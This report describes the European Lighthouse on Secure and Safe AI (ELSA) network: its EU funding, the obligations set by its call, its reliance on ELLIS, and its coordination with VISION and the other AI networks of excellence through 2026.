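# How the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) works with ELLIS, the other EU AI networks and Adra

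## The networks and what their EU funding required of them

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) was a network of research groups that studied how to make machine-learning systems secure and safe. It ran from September 2022 to August 2026 and was funded mostly by the European Union. Mario Fritz of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany, coordinated it. The European Commission, which manages the EU's research funding, calls this kind of project a "network of excellence", meaning a grant-funded project that links research groups in several countries around one theme and ends on a fixed date. Nine networks of excellence in AI and robotics started between 2020 and 2023, and ELSA was the one for safety and security.

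This report also refers to four other organisations and projects. ELLIS (European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems) is a non-profit society of machine-learning researchers founded in 2018, and ELSA grew out of it. VISION, an EU project that ran from 2020 to 2024, organised joint activities for the networks of excellence. Adra, the AI, Data and Robotics Association, is the private side of a public-private partnership with the Commission. It advises the Commission on what to fund through its Strategic Research, Innovation and Deployment Agenda (SRIDA). The AI-on-Demand platform is an EU-funded website where researchers share AI tools, datasets, courses and project results.

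### Members, money and dates

ELSA began with 26 founding members. ELLIS's launch announcement, *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022), lists 20 universities and research institutes, including ETH Zurich, Oxford and the Max Planck Society, and six companies, including the chip maker NVIDIA and the robot builder PAL Robotics. Fifteen more institutions joined in 2025, as ELLIS reported in *ELSA Expands*.

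At the launch, ELLIS put ELSA's funding at about 7.5 million euros from the EU and another 2.5 million from the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The exact EU grant was 7,434,059 euros, according to the entry *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI* in the Finnish research database Research.fi. CISPA's share was 3,430,875 euros, or 46% of the grant, and the next largest was the Computer Vision Center's, near Barcelona, at 532,291 euros. CISPA probably passed some of its money on, since ELSA also supported start-ups and paid for researchers' travel.

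The seven British and Swiss members were funded separately. CORDIS, the Commission's public database of research projects, lists them as partners, which contribute to the work but do not sign the grant agreement. University of Birmingham's *ELSA* records that the university drew on a scheme in which the British research funder UKRI underwrites projects under Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that succeeded Horizon 2020 in 2021. Four Italian universities also took part without signing, as affiliates of another participant. The other 15 of the 26 founders signed the grant agreement with the EU.

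ELSA's project description on CORDIS sets out three "grand challenges". The first is robustness guarantees and certification, which means showing that a model will work reliably even when someone tampers with its inputs. The second is private and robust collaborative learning at scale, where several parties train a model together without exposing their data to each other. The third is human-in-the-loop decision making, with rules and institutions that give people meaningful oversight of a system. The members planned to work on these challenges in six areas: health, autonomous driving, robotics, cybersecurity, multimedia and document processing.

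The original grant covered three years, to August 2025. The consortium already argued for at least one more year in its report on the period to February 2024, which CORDIS published as *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*. In 2025 the Commission agreed to move the end date to 31 August 2026. Engel (2025), in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*, credits the decision to ELSA's "high-impact results". That claim deserves some caution, because it comes from CISPA's own press release and at least two of the older networks also ran a year longer than first planned. The extension seems to have brought no new money, since University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project* lists the later end date with the original budget. The members held their last general assembly in Saarbrücken from 5 to 7 May 2026, according to ELLIS's *Final ELSA General Assembly*.

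### Nine networks, sometimes ten

The Commission chose the nine networks in three rounds, in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The table gives the later end date for projects that were extended.

| Network | Theme | Coordinator | Call | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Media | AI for media, society and democracy | CERTH, Greece | 2020 (H2020-ICT-48-2020) | Sept 2020 to Aug 2024 |
| ELISE | Basic research driven by machine learning | Aalto University, Finland | 2020 (H2020-ICT-48-2020) | Sept 2020 to Aug 2024 |
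| HumanE-AI-Net | AI that works together with people | DFKI, Germany | 2020 (H2020-ICT-48-2020) | Sept 2020 to Aug 2024 |
| TAILOR | Trustworthy AI through learning, optimisation and reasoning | Linköping University, Sweden | 2020 (H2020-ICT-48-2020) | Sept 2020 to Aug 2024 |
| euROBIN | AI-based robotics | German Aerospace Center (DLR) | 2021 (HORIZON-CL4-2021-DIGITAL-EMERGING-01) | July 2022 to June 2026 |
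| ELSA | Secure and safe AI | CISPA, Germany | 2021 (HORIZON-CL4-2021-HUMAN-01) | Sept 2022 to Aug 2026 |
| dAIEDGE | AI on devices at the edge of the network, outside data centres | DFKI, Germany | 2022 (HORIZON-CL4-2022-HUMAN-02) | Sept 2023 to Aug 2026 |
| ELIAS | AI for sustainability | University of Trento, Italy | 2022 (HORIZON-CL4-2022-HUMAN-02) | Sept 2023 to Aug 2027 |
| ENFIELD | Adaptive, green, human-centric and trustworthy AI | NTNU, Norway | 2022 (HORIZON-CL4-2022-HUMAN-02) | Sept 2023 to Aug 2026 |

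ELISE was first due to end in August 2023, according to *European Learning and Intelligent Systems Excellence* by its Czech partner, CIIRC CTU, but its last reporting period on CORDIS, under the same title, ran to 31 August 2024. HumanE-AI-Net started with funding for three years, according to DFKI's *HumanE-AI-Net* (2020), and finished after four. The dates for the networks of the 2022 round come from a brochure, the European Commission's *New Projects in AI, Data and Robotics* (2024), which prints ENFIELD's end date with a question mark. The end date of euROBIN is also slightly uncertain, because in September 2026, two months after the planned finish, DLR's *AI-powered robotics in Europe* (2026) still described it in the present tense as a network that DLR coordinates. Going by the table, ELIAS is the only one of the nine networks with funding left in December 2026.

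The Commission lists nine projects on its web page *Networks of Excellence* and puts its investment at over 100 million euros. Some sources mistakenly count ten because they include VISION. The mistake is easy to make because VISION answered the same 2020 call as the first four networks, so adding up the grants gives five, then two, then three, for a total of ten. The graphic on the Commission's page can add to the confusion because it shows the logos of VISION, Adra and the AI-on-Demand platform around the same centre as those of the networks.

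The nine networks were research and innovation actions, which pay for research, while VISION was a coordination and support action, which pays for meetings, communication and shared services. In the 2020 call, CORDIS's *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, the Commission sought up to four networks at up to 12 million euros each and one coordination action at up to 2 million, though these sums were guidance and applicants could request other amounts. They add up to 50 million euros, the same total given in FCAI's *The European Commission offers significant support to Europe's AI excellence*. The Commission therefore set aside about 4% of the money for a project dedicated to connecting the networks.

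### From a separate coordinator to duties inside the grant

Applicants for EU research money respond to a call text, in which the Commission describes what it wants to fund and what a proposal should contain. Successive call texts for the nine networks show that the Commission changed its mind about who should connect them.

In 2020 the Commission gave the job of connecting the networks mainly to the coordination action. This action was to build exchange among the selected networks and with the AI-on-Demand platform, and to save the networks money on work they would otherwise each do alone, such as organising events or handling calls for outside applicants. It was also to hold workshops to identify AI courses that could go into master's programmes outside computing. The networks had lighter duties towards each other. They were to cooperate with the coordination action and together form a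 "virtual laboratory" open to others. The Commission was much firmer about the platform. It described AI-on-Demand as the "backbone" of the networks, their source of tools, data and support services and their link to the wider community. In return, the networks were to make the tools and algorithms they developed available to everybody through the platform. The public-private partnership does not appear in the 2020 text.

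The Commission included no coordination action in the 2021 safety call, which ELSA won, and made coordination part of the research grant instead. According to CORDIS's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres: Pillars of the European AI lighthouse*, the new network had to integrate with and complement the activities of the 2020 networks, and its proposal was expected to "dedicate tasks to ensure this coherence". All proposals also had to allocate tasks to "cohesion activities" with the public-private partnership and its associated projects, including a coordination action that the Commission was funding for the partnership in the same round. VISION was still running, but its brief predated ELSA, and CORDIS describes its purpose as coordination between the four networks of the 2020 call. On paper, ELSA therefore had to fund its links to the other networks from its research budget, which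 left less for research.

The passage on the platform changed too. The Commission dropped the word "backbone" and asked applicants to "exploit tools such as the AI-on-demand platform", which left them considerable choice. But it also wanted the networks to develop and expand the platform, and to build into it mechanisms for testing results and measuring progress. This last request is more specific than anything in the 2020 passage, and it is awkward for ELSA, which set up its own benchmark platform. Members and outsiders have been able to download data and submit results there since June 2023, according to the consortium's first report to the Commission.

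Very little of this had to do with AI safety in particular. The Commission used the same sentences on coherence and cohesion in that year's robotics call, CORDIS's *European Network of Excellence Centres in Robotics (RIA)*, from which euROBIN came. Applicants in robotics also had to use and improve the AI-on-Demand platform, along with a second platform for robotics. These were standard terms for a network of excellence in 2021, so they are not evidence that the Commission saw a special link between ELSA and Adra, or between ELSA and any one sibling network. Only the subject matter was specific to ELSA's call. The Commission named technical robustness and safety, privacy-preserving techniques and infrastructures, and human agency and oversight, and the applicants gave ELSA's three research programmes the same names.

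In 2022 the Commission tied the research topics themselves to the partnership. The call, listed on CORDIS as *European Network of AI Excellence Centres: Expanding the European AI lighthouse*, offered two themes. One was "next generation AI", meaning basic research on new methods. The other was any research given priority in the latest SRIDA, provided that it complemented the networks already chosen. An agenda from Adra's side of the partnership thus helped determine which networks could exist, whereas in 2021 networks only had to keep in touch with the partnership once they were set up. Applicants also had to show how they would extend the coverage of the earlier networks, which, according to a footnote, included the one on safety and security. So dAIEDGE, ELIAS and ENFIELD had to define their work in relation to ELSA's from the start. ELSA's obligation towards them was vaguer, since they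 did not exist when it applied. The 2021 text mentions only developing "synergies" with other networks under the two EU programmes.

All the calls let a network pass up to 20% of its EU contribution to third parties, organisations outside the consortium that could join in its projects. In 2021 and 2022 the Commission also limited each recipient to 60,000 euros over the life of the project. The 2020 text has no such figure and refers applicants to the general conditions of the funding programme. For ELSA, 20% came to about 1.49 million euros, enough to give 24 recipients the full 60,000 euros. Angelov, the leader of one of ELSA's work packages, counts two ELSA calls for small firms in the slide deck *ELSA* (2026). According to Engel, ELSA had given twelve firms 60,000 euros each by June 2025. The total of 720,000 euros was just under half of what the ceiling allowed.

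### A checklist for ELSA

Call texts are good evidence of what the Commission wanted and what applicants had to promise to win funding, but not of whether they kept those promises. Apart from the limits on third-party money, the 2021 text sets no amounts for ELSA's duties towards other bodies. It doesn't specify a share of the budget, a number of joint events or shared datasets, or a minimum amount of staff time. A consortium could "dedicate tasks" to coherence by including one short task in its work plan and sending someone to a meeting twice a year. Knowing that a consortium met a duty therefore means little without knowing how much work it did.

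With that caution, ELSA's outward duties under the 2021 call come down to six points that its record can confirm or contradict:

1. Set aside tasks for coherence with the four networks of the 2020 call, and do work that complements theirs.
2. Seek synergies with the other networks of excellence, including later ones.
3. Share tools, results and other resources with the scientific community, using means such as the AI-on-Demand platform.
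4. Develop the platform further, and build tests of scientific progress into it.
5. Set aside tasks for cohesion with the public-private partnership on AI, data and robotics, and with the projects around it.
6. Keep any money for third parties within 20% of the EU contribution and 60,000 euros per recipient.

The sixth point is a limit on something optional, and the payments to the twelve firms fit within it. The others are open.

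The list omits two things that turn out to matter. One is a research agenda shared between networks. The Commission asked each network to develop and carry out "common research agendas", but this most naturally means an agenda shared by that network's own members. The 2021 text did not require ELSA to write one together with the other networks, so when the networks later did so, they went beyond what ELSA's call required.

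None of the call texts mentions ELLIS either. The Commission wanted leading researchers from excellent centres and left applicants to find them. ELSA's founders proposed building the network on ELLIS's research programmes, local units and PhD programme, and made this a central part of the project description on CORDIS.

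## How ELSA was built on ELLIS

ELLIS, based in Tübingen, Germany, grew from 274 members in 2019 to 1,942 at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Its work has three parts: research programmes, local units, and a programme for PhD students and postdocs. ELSA adopted the same three parts and recruited most of its people from ELLIS's.

ELLIS has 16 research programmes, with 46 directors and 265 members in total. Each is a small group of specialists from several countries who share a subject and hold workshops together. Two programmes clearly overlap with ELSA's subject. Robust Machine Learning works on making systems reliable and verifying that they are. Two of its three directors are at Oxford, one of ELSA's founding members. Human-centric Machine Learning covers transparency, fairness and accountability. One of its directors, Plamen Angelov of Lancaster University, also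 led ELSA's work on human-in-the-loop decision making. But none of the 16 programmes has privacy or security in its title, so ELSA had no existing ELLIS programme for its challenge on private collaborative learning.

An ELLIS unit brings together researchers in one place, often from several institutions. At the end of 2025 ELLIS had 41 units, an associate unit in Lviv, and two larger institutes in Tübingen and Finland. CISPA, ELSA's coordinator, belongs to the Saarbrücken unit, and Angelov likewise matches ELSA's other founding members to ELLIS units.

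Each student in the PhD programme has two advisors, normally in different European countries, and spends at least six months with the second. Most students enter through an annual central call. ELLIS members can also nominate candidates who have already published at a leading venue.

### What each side supplied

ELLIS mainly gave ELSA a pool of already vetted researchers. A new ELLIS member needs a PhD, a record of regular publication, and endorsements from two existing members who work in a different country and have a different nationality. Candidates for the two higher ranks, Fellow and Scholar, go through a formal review. In the 2024 call, ELLIS accepted 161 of 240 nominees. An international committee assesses proposals for new units.

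ELSA's slides list these reviews under the heading "Common Understanding of Excellence". Relying on them probably saved ELSA a lot of work, but they weren't designed for a safety network. ELLIS judges a proposed unit on scientific excellence, research leadership, long-term institutional commitment and integration into the wider network. A group with an outstanding record in computer vision could pass even if nobody in it worked on safety.

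ELSA supplied money, which ELLIS needed because it relies heavily on volunteers. By the end of 2025 ELSA had paid travel costs for 170 participants at summer and winter schools and 53 at ELLIS doctoral symposiums, and had supported 90 research visits. It also ran benchmarks and two calls for small firms, neither of which came with ELLIS membership. In the first call ELSA chose six firms from 81 applications, according to its first report to the Commission (*Periodic Reporting for period 1*, on CORDIS). ELLIS counts five winners in that call, so one of the six probably dropped out, and seven in the second.

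The PhD programme that ELSA took from ELLIS was itself the result of an earlier EU grant. ELISE, the older network of excellence that also grew out of ELLIS, says it established the programme. In its final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, ELISE reports recruiting 434 PhD students and postdocs from over 8,000 applicants, against a target of 200. ELLIS (2024) says that ELISE funded the programme until 2024 and that ELIAS, the sustainability network, continued it. It says only that ELSA "expanded" the programme.

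### Fifteen new members from eleven units

The fifteen institutions that joined ELSA in 2025 represent eleven ELLIS units, because one unit can contain several institutions. Engel (2025), in *15 research institutions and universities join "ELSA"*, lists four institutions from the Lisbon unit, two from Jena, and one each from Alicante, Delft, Freiburg, Graz, Linz, Lviv, Prague, Vienna and Warsaw. ELLIS accordingly calls all fifteen "ELLIS-affiliated". ELLIS Unit Modena's *ELSA Network Expands with Fifteen New Members* describes eleven ELLIS units as "among" the new members, and wording like this may cause confusion by implying that the other four came from elsewhere.

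The sources also differ in smaller ways. ELLIS's list has only 14 names because it leaves out Delft. ELLIS's annual report gives 17 new members from 12 units, but links to the announcement of 15. Two more institutions may have joined later in the year, or the figure may be a mistake.

The expansion brought in six countries that had no founding member: Austria, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Ukraine. Every new member on Engel's list belongs to an ELLIS unit, so the expansion stayed within ELLIS. ELSA had only eleven months of funding left at that point. Engel describes the newcomers' role as exchanging ideas and providing contact people, and mentions no money for them. Joining in 2025 therefore probably involved much less than signing the grant agreement in 2022.

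### How many PhD applicants chose ELSA's topics

Angelov's slides from April 2026 list 3,200 registrations for the ELLIS PhD programme and 1,500 applicants, over a third of them in "ELSA topics" and two thirds from Europe. The slide has no year on it. Judging by registrations alone, the figures could be from the 2023/24 round, when more than 3,160 people registered, or from 2024/25, when around 3,200 did (ELLIS, 2025).

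The slide's figures almost certainly describe the later round, 2024/25. ELLIS (2026) reports 2,111 completed applications for 2025/26, an increase of 43%, which implies about 1,480 the year before, close to the slide's 1,500. The slide's figures were therefore one round out of date by April 2026.

The slide's European share of two thirds is harder to explain, because about half of the applications in 2023/24 came from outside Europe and only 25% of applicants in 2025/26 had a European nationality. It is closer to the share of admitted students living in Europe (69% in 2025/26), so the slide may mix applicants with admitted students.

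Another slide in the same deck gives "over 300" applications in ELSA topics, although a third of 1,500 is 500. The lower number may come from an older presentation. ELLIS (2022) reported that more than 1,900 people registered in 2022. If just under half of them completed their applications, as in later rounds, a third of the completed applications would be about 300.

Neither number is good evidence of ELSA's influence. Students can name several research interests, and robust and trustworthy machine learning could well be popular without ELSA. Most applicants are also rejected; ELLIS selected 90 people in the 2024/25 round. The share of new students who join supervisors at ELSA-linked institutions would be better evidence than a count of applicants. For ELIAS, that share was about 40% of the roughly 100 students who started in the 2024/25 cohort.

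### The lighthouse committee

ELLIS has a Lighthouse Coordination Committee for the large projects built on ELLIS. Two of them, ELSA and ELIAS, have "lighthouse" in their names. Mario Fritz, ELSA's coordinator, leads the committee, and Miriam Schwartz, also of CISPA, coordinates it. In its first report to the Commission, ELSA said it had "initiated" the committee. ELISE says it helped ELLIS set up permanent "areas" with committees, including for collaboration with other networks of excellence. Both projects were describing their own achievements, but their claims are compatible if ELISE helped design the structure and ELSA started this committee.

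The committee continued after ELISE ended, but it is unclear whether it has continued after ELSA. ELLIS's *Organisation*, the society's list of committees, included it in November 2025, and ELLIS still listed it under Fritz at the end of May 2026, three months before ELSA's funding ended. Even a later listing wouldn't prove that the committee still exists, because ELLIS is slow to update its website. In early September 2026 ELLIS still described ELSA as a current project with 26 members, a year after the expansion. The committee would still have work to do, since other projects built on ELLIS are running, but both people in charge of it work at CISPA, which no longer has the ELSA grant.

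The committee gave ELSA's coordinator a formal position inside ELLIS, which is a closer tie than a partnership agreement. But a list of its officers doesn't show how often they met or whether any project changed its plans as a result.

### ELISE, ELIAS and ELLIOT

ELSA was one of several EU projects built on ELLIS. The first, ELISE, had 70 partners, including 23 "organising nodes" that ran its activities. It helped ELLIS grow from 34 units in 2022 to 41. It also supported 32 small firms, compared with ELSA's 12.

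ELIAS has 35 partners in 17 countries and funds longer stays abroad than ELSA did. It has supported 73 exchanges totalling over 6,400 days, an average of nearly three months each. About 70% of the people whose travel ELSA funded went to schools and symposiums, which usually last a few days.

The newest project, ELLIOT, runs from July 2025 to June 2029. It has 25 million euros, more than three times ELSA's EU grant, and 30 partners in 12 countries, according to CISPA's *ELLIOT* (2025). The partners are developing open foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that can handle video, text and sensor data. ELLIOT is a research project, not another network of excellence. CERTH in Greece coordinates it and also coordinated AI4Media, a network outside the ELLIS family. Fritz is one of ELLIOT's principal investigators and works on areas including fairness and security.

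ELLIOT has in turn changed ELLIS by nominating new Fellows and Scholars, moving existing Fellows into the Multimodal Learning research programme, and appointing a new co-director there. These effects on an ELLIS research programme are more specific than any recorded for ELSA.

The table shows nine ELSA members that also took part in ELISE or ELLIOT. It draws on the ELLIOT partner list and on the organising nodes listed in ELLIS's *ELISE*.

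| ELSA member | Organising node of ELISE | Partner in ELLIOT |
|---|---|---|
| CISPA (coordinator) | No | Yes |
| ETH Zurich (founder) | Yes | Yes |
| Computer Vision Center (founder) | No | Yes |
| Max Planck Society (founder) | Yes | No |
| University of Oxford (founder) | Yes | No |
| University of Modena and Reggio Emilia | No | Yes |
| Czech Technical University in Prague (joined 2025) | Yes | Yes |
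| Johannes Kepler University Linz (joined 2025) | Yes | No |
| ELLIS Alicante (joined 2025) | No | Yes |

ETH Zurich is an associated partner of ELIAS too, so it has been in all four projects. The networks also share people. Nuria Oliver directs ELLIS Alicante, is vice president of ELLIS, and is a director of the Human-centric Machine Learning programme alongside Angelov.

### Did ELSA lead to new joint work?

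Shared membership shows that ELSA's researchers could find each other easily and that many of the same institutions kept winning EU money for projects built on ELLIS, but not that ELSA led to any joint work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The main problem is selection, because ELSA recruited from ELLIS members, and ELLIS's endorsement rule means researchers usually need contacts in other countries before they can join.

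Publication counts have the same problem. ELLIS counted 1,591 papers from 2025 that were co-written by ELLIS members from at least two countries (the same annual report elsewhere gives the figure as 1,584). But ELLIS's membership nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, which would have led to more joint papers even without ELSA.

Some of the papers on ELSA's slides are weak examples of new collaboration. Fritz and Bernt Schiele co-wrote one on certified explanations of image models, but both hold posts at Saarland University, so they probably did not need a European network to meet. A stronger candidate is the dataset from a 2024 competition in which teams attacked and defended language models. It has many more authors, including researchers from CISPA and ETH Zurich, and the slides link it to an ELSA benchmark.

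The 90 research visits are probably the best evidence, because ELSA paid for each of them. But some visitors may have been ELLIS PhD students, who have to spend six months with a second advisor anyway and might have found funding elsewhere. A proper test would compare how often pairs of research groups inside ELSA published together before and after September 2022 with the same figures for similar pairs of ELLIS groups outside it. This would be fairly easy to do, because ELLIS already collects yearly data on joint papers.

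### After August 2026

ELSA invited ELLIS members, other networks, companies and EU policymakers to its final general assembly in May 2026, and offered awards for start-ups that pitched their work there. A hackathon championship on AI and cybersecurity, also among the plans on Angelov's slides, ended with a final in Saarbrücken in July. CISPA reported that 17 teams competed in the final and about 300 people took part overall.

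ELSA's travel grants have ended. By late November 2026, ELLIS's *Mobility Programs* listed the ELSA grant under "Concluded Projects". Other projects have filled only part of the gap. ELSA helped fund travel to the 2024 doctoral symposium in Paris, according to ELLIS Doctoral Symposium's *EDS Mobility Grants*. For the 2026 symposium in Lisbon, ELLIS Doctoral Symposium's *Mobility funding* lists grants from ELIAS and from ELIZA, a German graduate school that connects seven ELLIS units, but the ELIZA grants are only for students based at its German sites. ELIAS has also paused its research exchange grants for applicants outside its funded partners, so a safety researcher elsewhere in Europe now has fewer options than in 2025.

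ELLIS links to a review page for ELSA, as it does for ELISE, so some record of the project should survive on ELLIS's site. It is less clear who will maintain ELSA's own website and benchmark platform. The platform is the greater worry, because someone has to accept submissions and update the results.

Angelov lists four projects as follow-ups to ELSA. In April 2026, only ELLIOT had funding. It started while ELSA was still running, with a different coordinator and main subject. ELLE, a proposal to the EU's Marie Curie programme for research training, was in negotiations, which normally means it had passed evaluation. Another EU proposal, under a 2025 call on digital and emerging technologies, was still under review, and an application to the German research ministry was in preparation.

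## What VISION and the sibling networks did together

ELSA was connected to ELISE and ELIAS through ELLIS, but it shared no parent body with the other six networks. VISION was responsible for bringing all the networks together. ELSA and VISION overlapped from September 2022 to August 2024.

### A coordinator with roots in CLAIRE

Holger Hoos of Leiden University led VISION and its nine partners. He also chaired the board of CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for AI Research in Europe (now CAIRNE), another European association of AI researchers. CLAIRE describes VISION as "fundamentally based on the vision and objectives of CLAIRE" and gives this as the reason Hoos led it. It also says the nine partner organisations include 31 of its members.

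VISION's last report, which CORDIS published for the year to August 2024, lists the partners' affiliations. Six of the nine had ties to CLAIRE: Leiden, CIIRC in Prague, DFKI in Germany, FBK in Italy, Inria in France and TNO in the Netherlands. Only CIIRC and Inria had ties to ELLIS. The other three partners (Thales, University College Cork and the consultancy Intellera) had links to AI4EU, the project that set up the AI-on-Demand platform, or to Europe's network of digital innovation hubs.

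The split probably reflects a difference in scope. ELLIS is a society for machine learning, while CLAIRE covers all of AI, including older branches such as logical reasoning and planning. CORDIS's *Making sure Europe stays at the forefront of AI developments* presents VISION as a remedy for a fragmented field, in which researchers struggle to build systems that "draw from methods across a broader spectrum of AI techniques". CLAIRE's broader scope suited that aim better. ELISE and ELSA were machine-learning projects, and their founders turned to ELLIS.

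The two camps overlapped, since CIIRC was also a partner in ELISE and its parent university joined ELSA in 2025. But CLAIRE's early plans for VISION favoured some networks over others. CLAIRE wanted to hold workshops with VISION where companies from one industry would meet AI researchers, and it named HumanE-AI-Net and TAILOR as partners, but not ELISE or AI4Media.

### From four networks to nine

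VISION's last report still puts the four networks of the 2020 call (ICT-48) first, as its original brief did, but VISION included more networks in stages. A picture caption in the report reads "ICT-48 +2", and the extra two are presumably ELSA and euROBIN, which started in 2022. By October 2023 VISION was surveying all nine networks. It probably just let the newcomers into meetings it was already holding, which would have taken little extra work.

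VISION reported these regular meetings for its last year:

| Group | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Project coordinators | Every three months |
| Project managers | Monthly |
| Communications staff | Monthly |
| Working group on collaboration with industry | Every two months |
| Working group on the ecosystem map | Regular, no interval given |
| Working group on the doctoral academy AIDA | Occasional |
| Working group on the joint research agenda | Occasional |

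The first four rows add up to 34 meetings in a year, if they all took place. That is far more than the token effort that ELSA's call would have allowed. But VISION was describing its own work. It mentions representatives from all the networks but gives no attendance figures, so ELSA's staff may have joined every meeting or only a few.

VISION and the networks also held larger gatherings. AIhub's *European Vision for AI 2021* (2021) describes a public morning of talks that VISION held with the first four networks in April 2021, before ELSA existed. VISION later listed community workshops for the networks in Siena in June 2023 and in Thessaloniki in June 2024. dAIEDGE's *D1.2* (2025) reports that dAIEDGE presented its plan for a "virtual research lab" for edge AI to the other networks at Thessaloniki. VISION's September 2023 workshop on trusted AI was the closest of these events to ELSA's subject,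 but its listing doesn't name the networks that took part.

### A common logo and a doctoral academy

After a review of its first three years, VISION spent part of its last year on a common visual identity. It proposed a symbol that each network could add to its own logo to signal a joint commitment to "European excellence in trustworthy AI". ENFIELD seems to have adopted it, because the name of the logo file on ENFIELD's home page includes "ainoe", short for "AI network of excellence". VISION also produced videos about all nine networks. AI-on-Demand Platform's *Know Your European AI Networks of Excellence!* (2024) thanks ELSA, among others, for contributing. The logos and videos made the networks easier to recognise as a group, but they required very little cooperation between researchers.

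VISION and the four networks of the 2020 call built the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA) together. The European Commission credits it with a standard curriculum for PhD students in AI, exchanges for junior and senior researchers, and summer schools.

ELSA probably had little need for AIDA, since it already had the ELLIS PhD programme. The text of Angelov's April 2026 slides covers ELSA's doctoral work without mentioning AIDA or VISION. Europe had two parallel doctoral schemes in AI, and ELISE helped build both.

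### The survey of all nine networks

The best numbers on joint activity come from a VISION survey of who works on what in European AI. Claudio Lazo of TNO, the Dutch research organisation, presented the results in June 2024. Lazo (2024) reports in *AI research & innovation ecosystem mapping* that the survey opened in October 2023 and asked organisations about their type, size, network memberships and level of activity in a list of research topics and application areas.

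The organisers took 12 research areas and 12 application areas from CLAIRE and combined them with the topics of AAAI-23, the 2023 edition of a large AI conference. They kept each list to 12 headings but let the networks add as many subtopics as they wanted. This produced 311 research subtopics, from 60 in machine learning down to four in AI hardware, and 127 application subtopics.

ELSA's subject has no clear place in this scheme. "Safety & Security" is listed as an application area, alongside agriculture and health, so it probably refers to uses of AI in fields such as policing or cyber defence. None of the 12 research headings is about making AI itself safe or secure. Researchers could presumably enter robustness or privacy as subtopics of machine learning, but a company looking for ELSA's kind of expertise would have had to know to look there.

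By June 2024 the survey had 269 responses for 334 memberships, a rate of 80.5%. The table gives Lazo's counts for each network and the response rates calculated from them.

| Network | Responses | Member organisations | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Media | 32 | 32 | 100% |
| ELISE | 32 | 33 | 97% |
| euROBIN | 30 | 31 | 97% |
| ENFIELD | 33 | 35 | 94% |
| TAILOR | 46 | 55 | 84% |
| HumanE-AI-Net | 45 | 54 | 83% |
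| ELSA | 17 | 27 | 63% |
| dAIEDGE | 20 | 35 | 57% |
| ELIAS | 14 | 32 | 44% |

The four networks of the 2020 call returned 155 of 174 possible responses (89%), and the five later ones returned 114 of 160 (71%). ENFIELD reached 94% although it started only a month before the survey opened, in the same month as dAIEDGE and ELIAS, so the older networks' longer work with VISION doesn't explain the difference. Ties to ELLIS don't explain it either, because ELISE reached 97% while ELSA and ELIAS were near the bottom. The rates may mostly reflect how persistently each network's office reminded its members to respond.

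A response rate also measures participation in one exercise, not collaboration. All 32 members of AI4Media could have filled in the form without working with another network. Ten of ELSA's 27 members had not responded after eight months, but some of them could have been working closely with groups elsewhere.

Lazo gives another total, 228, labelled "no dupl." but not defined. It most likely counts the distinct organisations that responded. An organisation in two networks, such as DFKI, would appear twice among the 269 responses but once among the 228. If so, at most 65 other organisations account for the 65 missing responses, so at least 78% of all organisations took part (228 of 293), and double counting did little to inflate the headline rate. The 228 could also be the number of distinct organisations in the nine networks, whether or not they responded.

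VISION turned the answers into a searchable website, which it meant to integrate with the AI-on-Demand platform. In November 2024, after VISION had ended, AI-on-Demand Platform's *Ecosystem mapping* (2024) still listed a prototype as the goal. Lazo lists seven efforts similar to VISION's, including a catalogue of ELLIS labs made by ELISE and a map of AI topics made for TAILOR, and describes a plan to combine some of this work under Adra.

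### ELSA's contacts outside the ELLIS family

Direct contacts between ELSA and the six networks outside the ELLIS family are harder to find. ELLIS announced that partner networks would take part in ELSA's general assembly in Brussels in June 2025, and ELSA invited them again to the final one in May 2026. The announcement and invitation don't show who attended or what they discussed.

The clearest case is a session on AI policy and standards, part of a question-and-answer series that dAIEDGE promoted. According to ENFIELD's March 2026 newsletter (ENFIELD, 2026), speakers from ELSA, ENFIELD and dAIEDGE gave short presentations and took questions, alongside two projects from outside the nine networks, NoLeFa and EUSAiR. It was a modest exchange on a subject close to ELSA's work.

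The same newsletter describes closer cooperation that did not include ELSA. ENFIELD, dAIEDGE, euROBIN and ELIAS organised a full-day workshop on edge AI for robotics at HiPEAC 2026, a computing conference, with peer-reviewed presentations and a panel. The topics included the integrity and security of AI that companies rent as an online service. ELSA would have been an obvious partner, since it worked on security and had named robotics as one of its six application areas. A divide between ELLIS and the other networks probably doesn't explain its absence, since ELIAS took part. ELSA may have had other priorities in its last year.

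These are records of events, so they would miss papers written by researchers who met through the networks, and most contacts between individual members. Even so, there is much less evidence of collaboration here than between ELSA and ELLIS.

### Who coordinated the networks after August 2024

VISION ended at the same time as the four networks of the 2020 call. VISION wrote on its website that it expected the five later networks to continue the joint activities until 2026 or 2027. dAIEDGE took on the most visible part of this work.

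dAIEDGE was a natural candidate because DFKI, its coordinator, had been a partner in VISION, and dAIEDGE's first work package included a task for "AI community mobilization". CORDIS's *A network of excellence for distributed, trustworthy, efficient and scalable AI* lists among the project's outputs a document with plans for organising a "European AI Lighthouse", a name the Commission had used for the networks as a whole.

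In April 2025, dAIEDGE was still preparing to take over VISION's community newsletter (dAIEDGE, 2025). The first issue under the new title, *AI NoE Newsletter*, came out around the start of June, nine months after VISION ended, and dAIEDGE (2025) reported 1,000 followers. By the second issue, in November, dAIEDGE (2025) put the community at more than 2,500 people. The newsletter covered ten projects, including ELSA, but five of them had already ended.

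A newsletter about every five months involves much less coordination than 34 meetings a year. The networks may have kept some of the regular calls, but only newsletters, sessions and conferences appear in the public accounts from 2025 and 2026. Money could be one reason for the change, since dAIEDGE had to fund the work from a research grant.

ENFIELD's final conference, held in Brussels in July 2026, included a panel on research funding after the networks of excellence. DFKI's *dAIEDGE and ENFIELD discuss the future of European AI collaboration* (2026) describes the discussion. Alain Pagani, dAIEDGE's coordinator, and Cécile Huet, who heads the Commission unit for AI and robotics innovation, joined researchers from NTNU and CERTH to discuss how the communities could continue after the projects ended. DFKI reports no new body or budget for this. dAIEDGE and ELSA were both due to end the following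 month.

### Does RAISE continue any of this?

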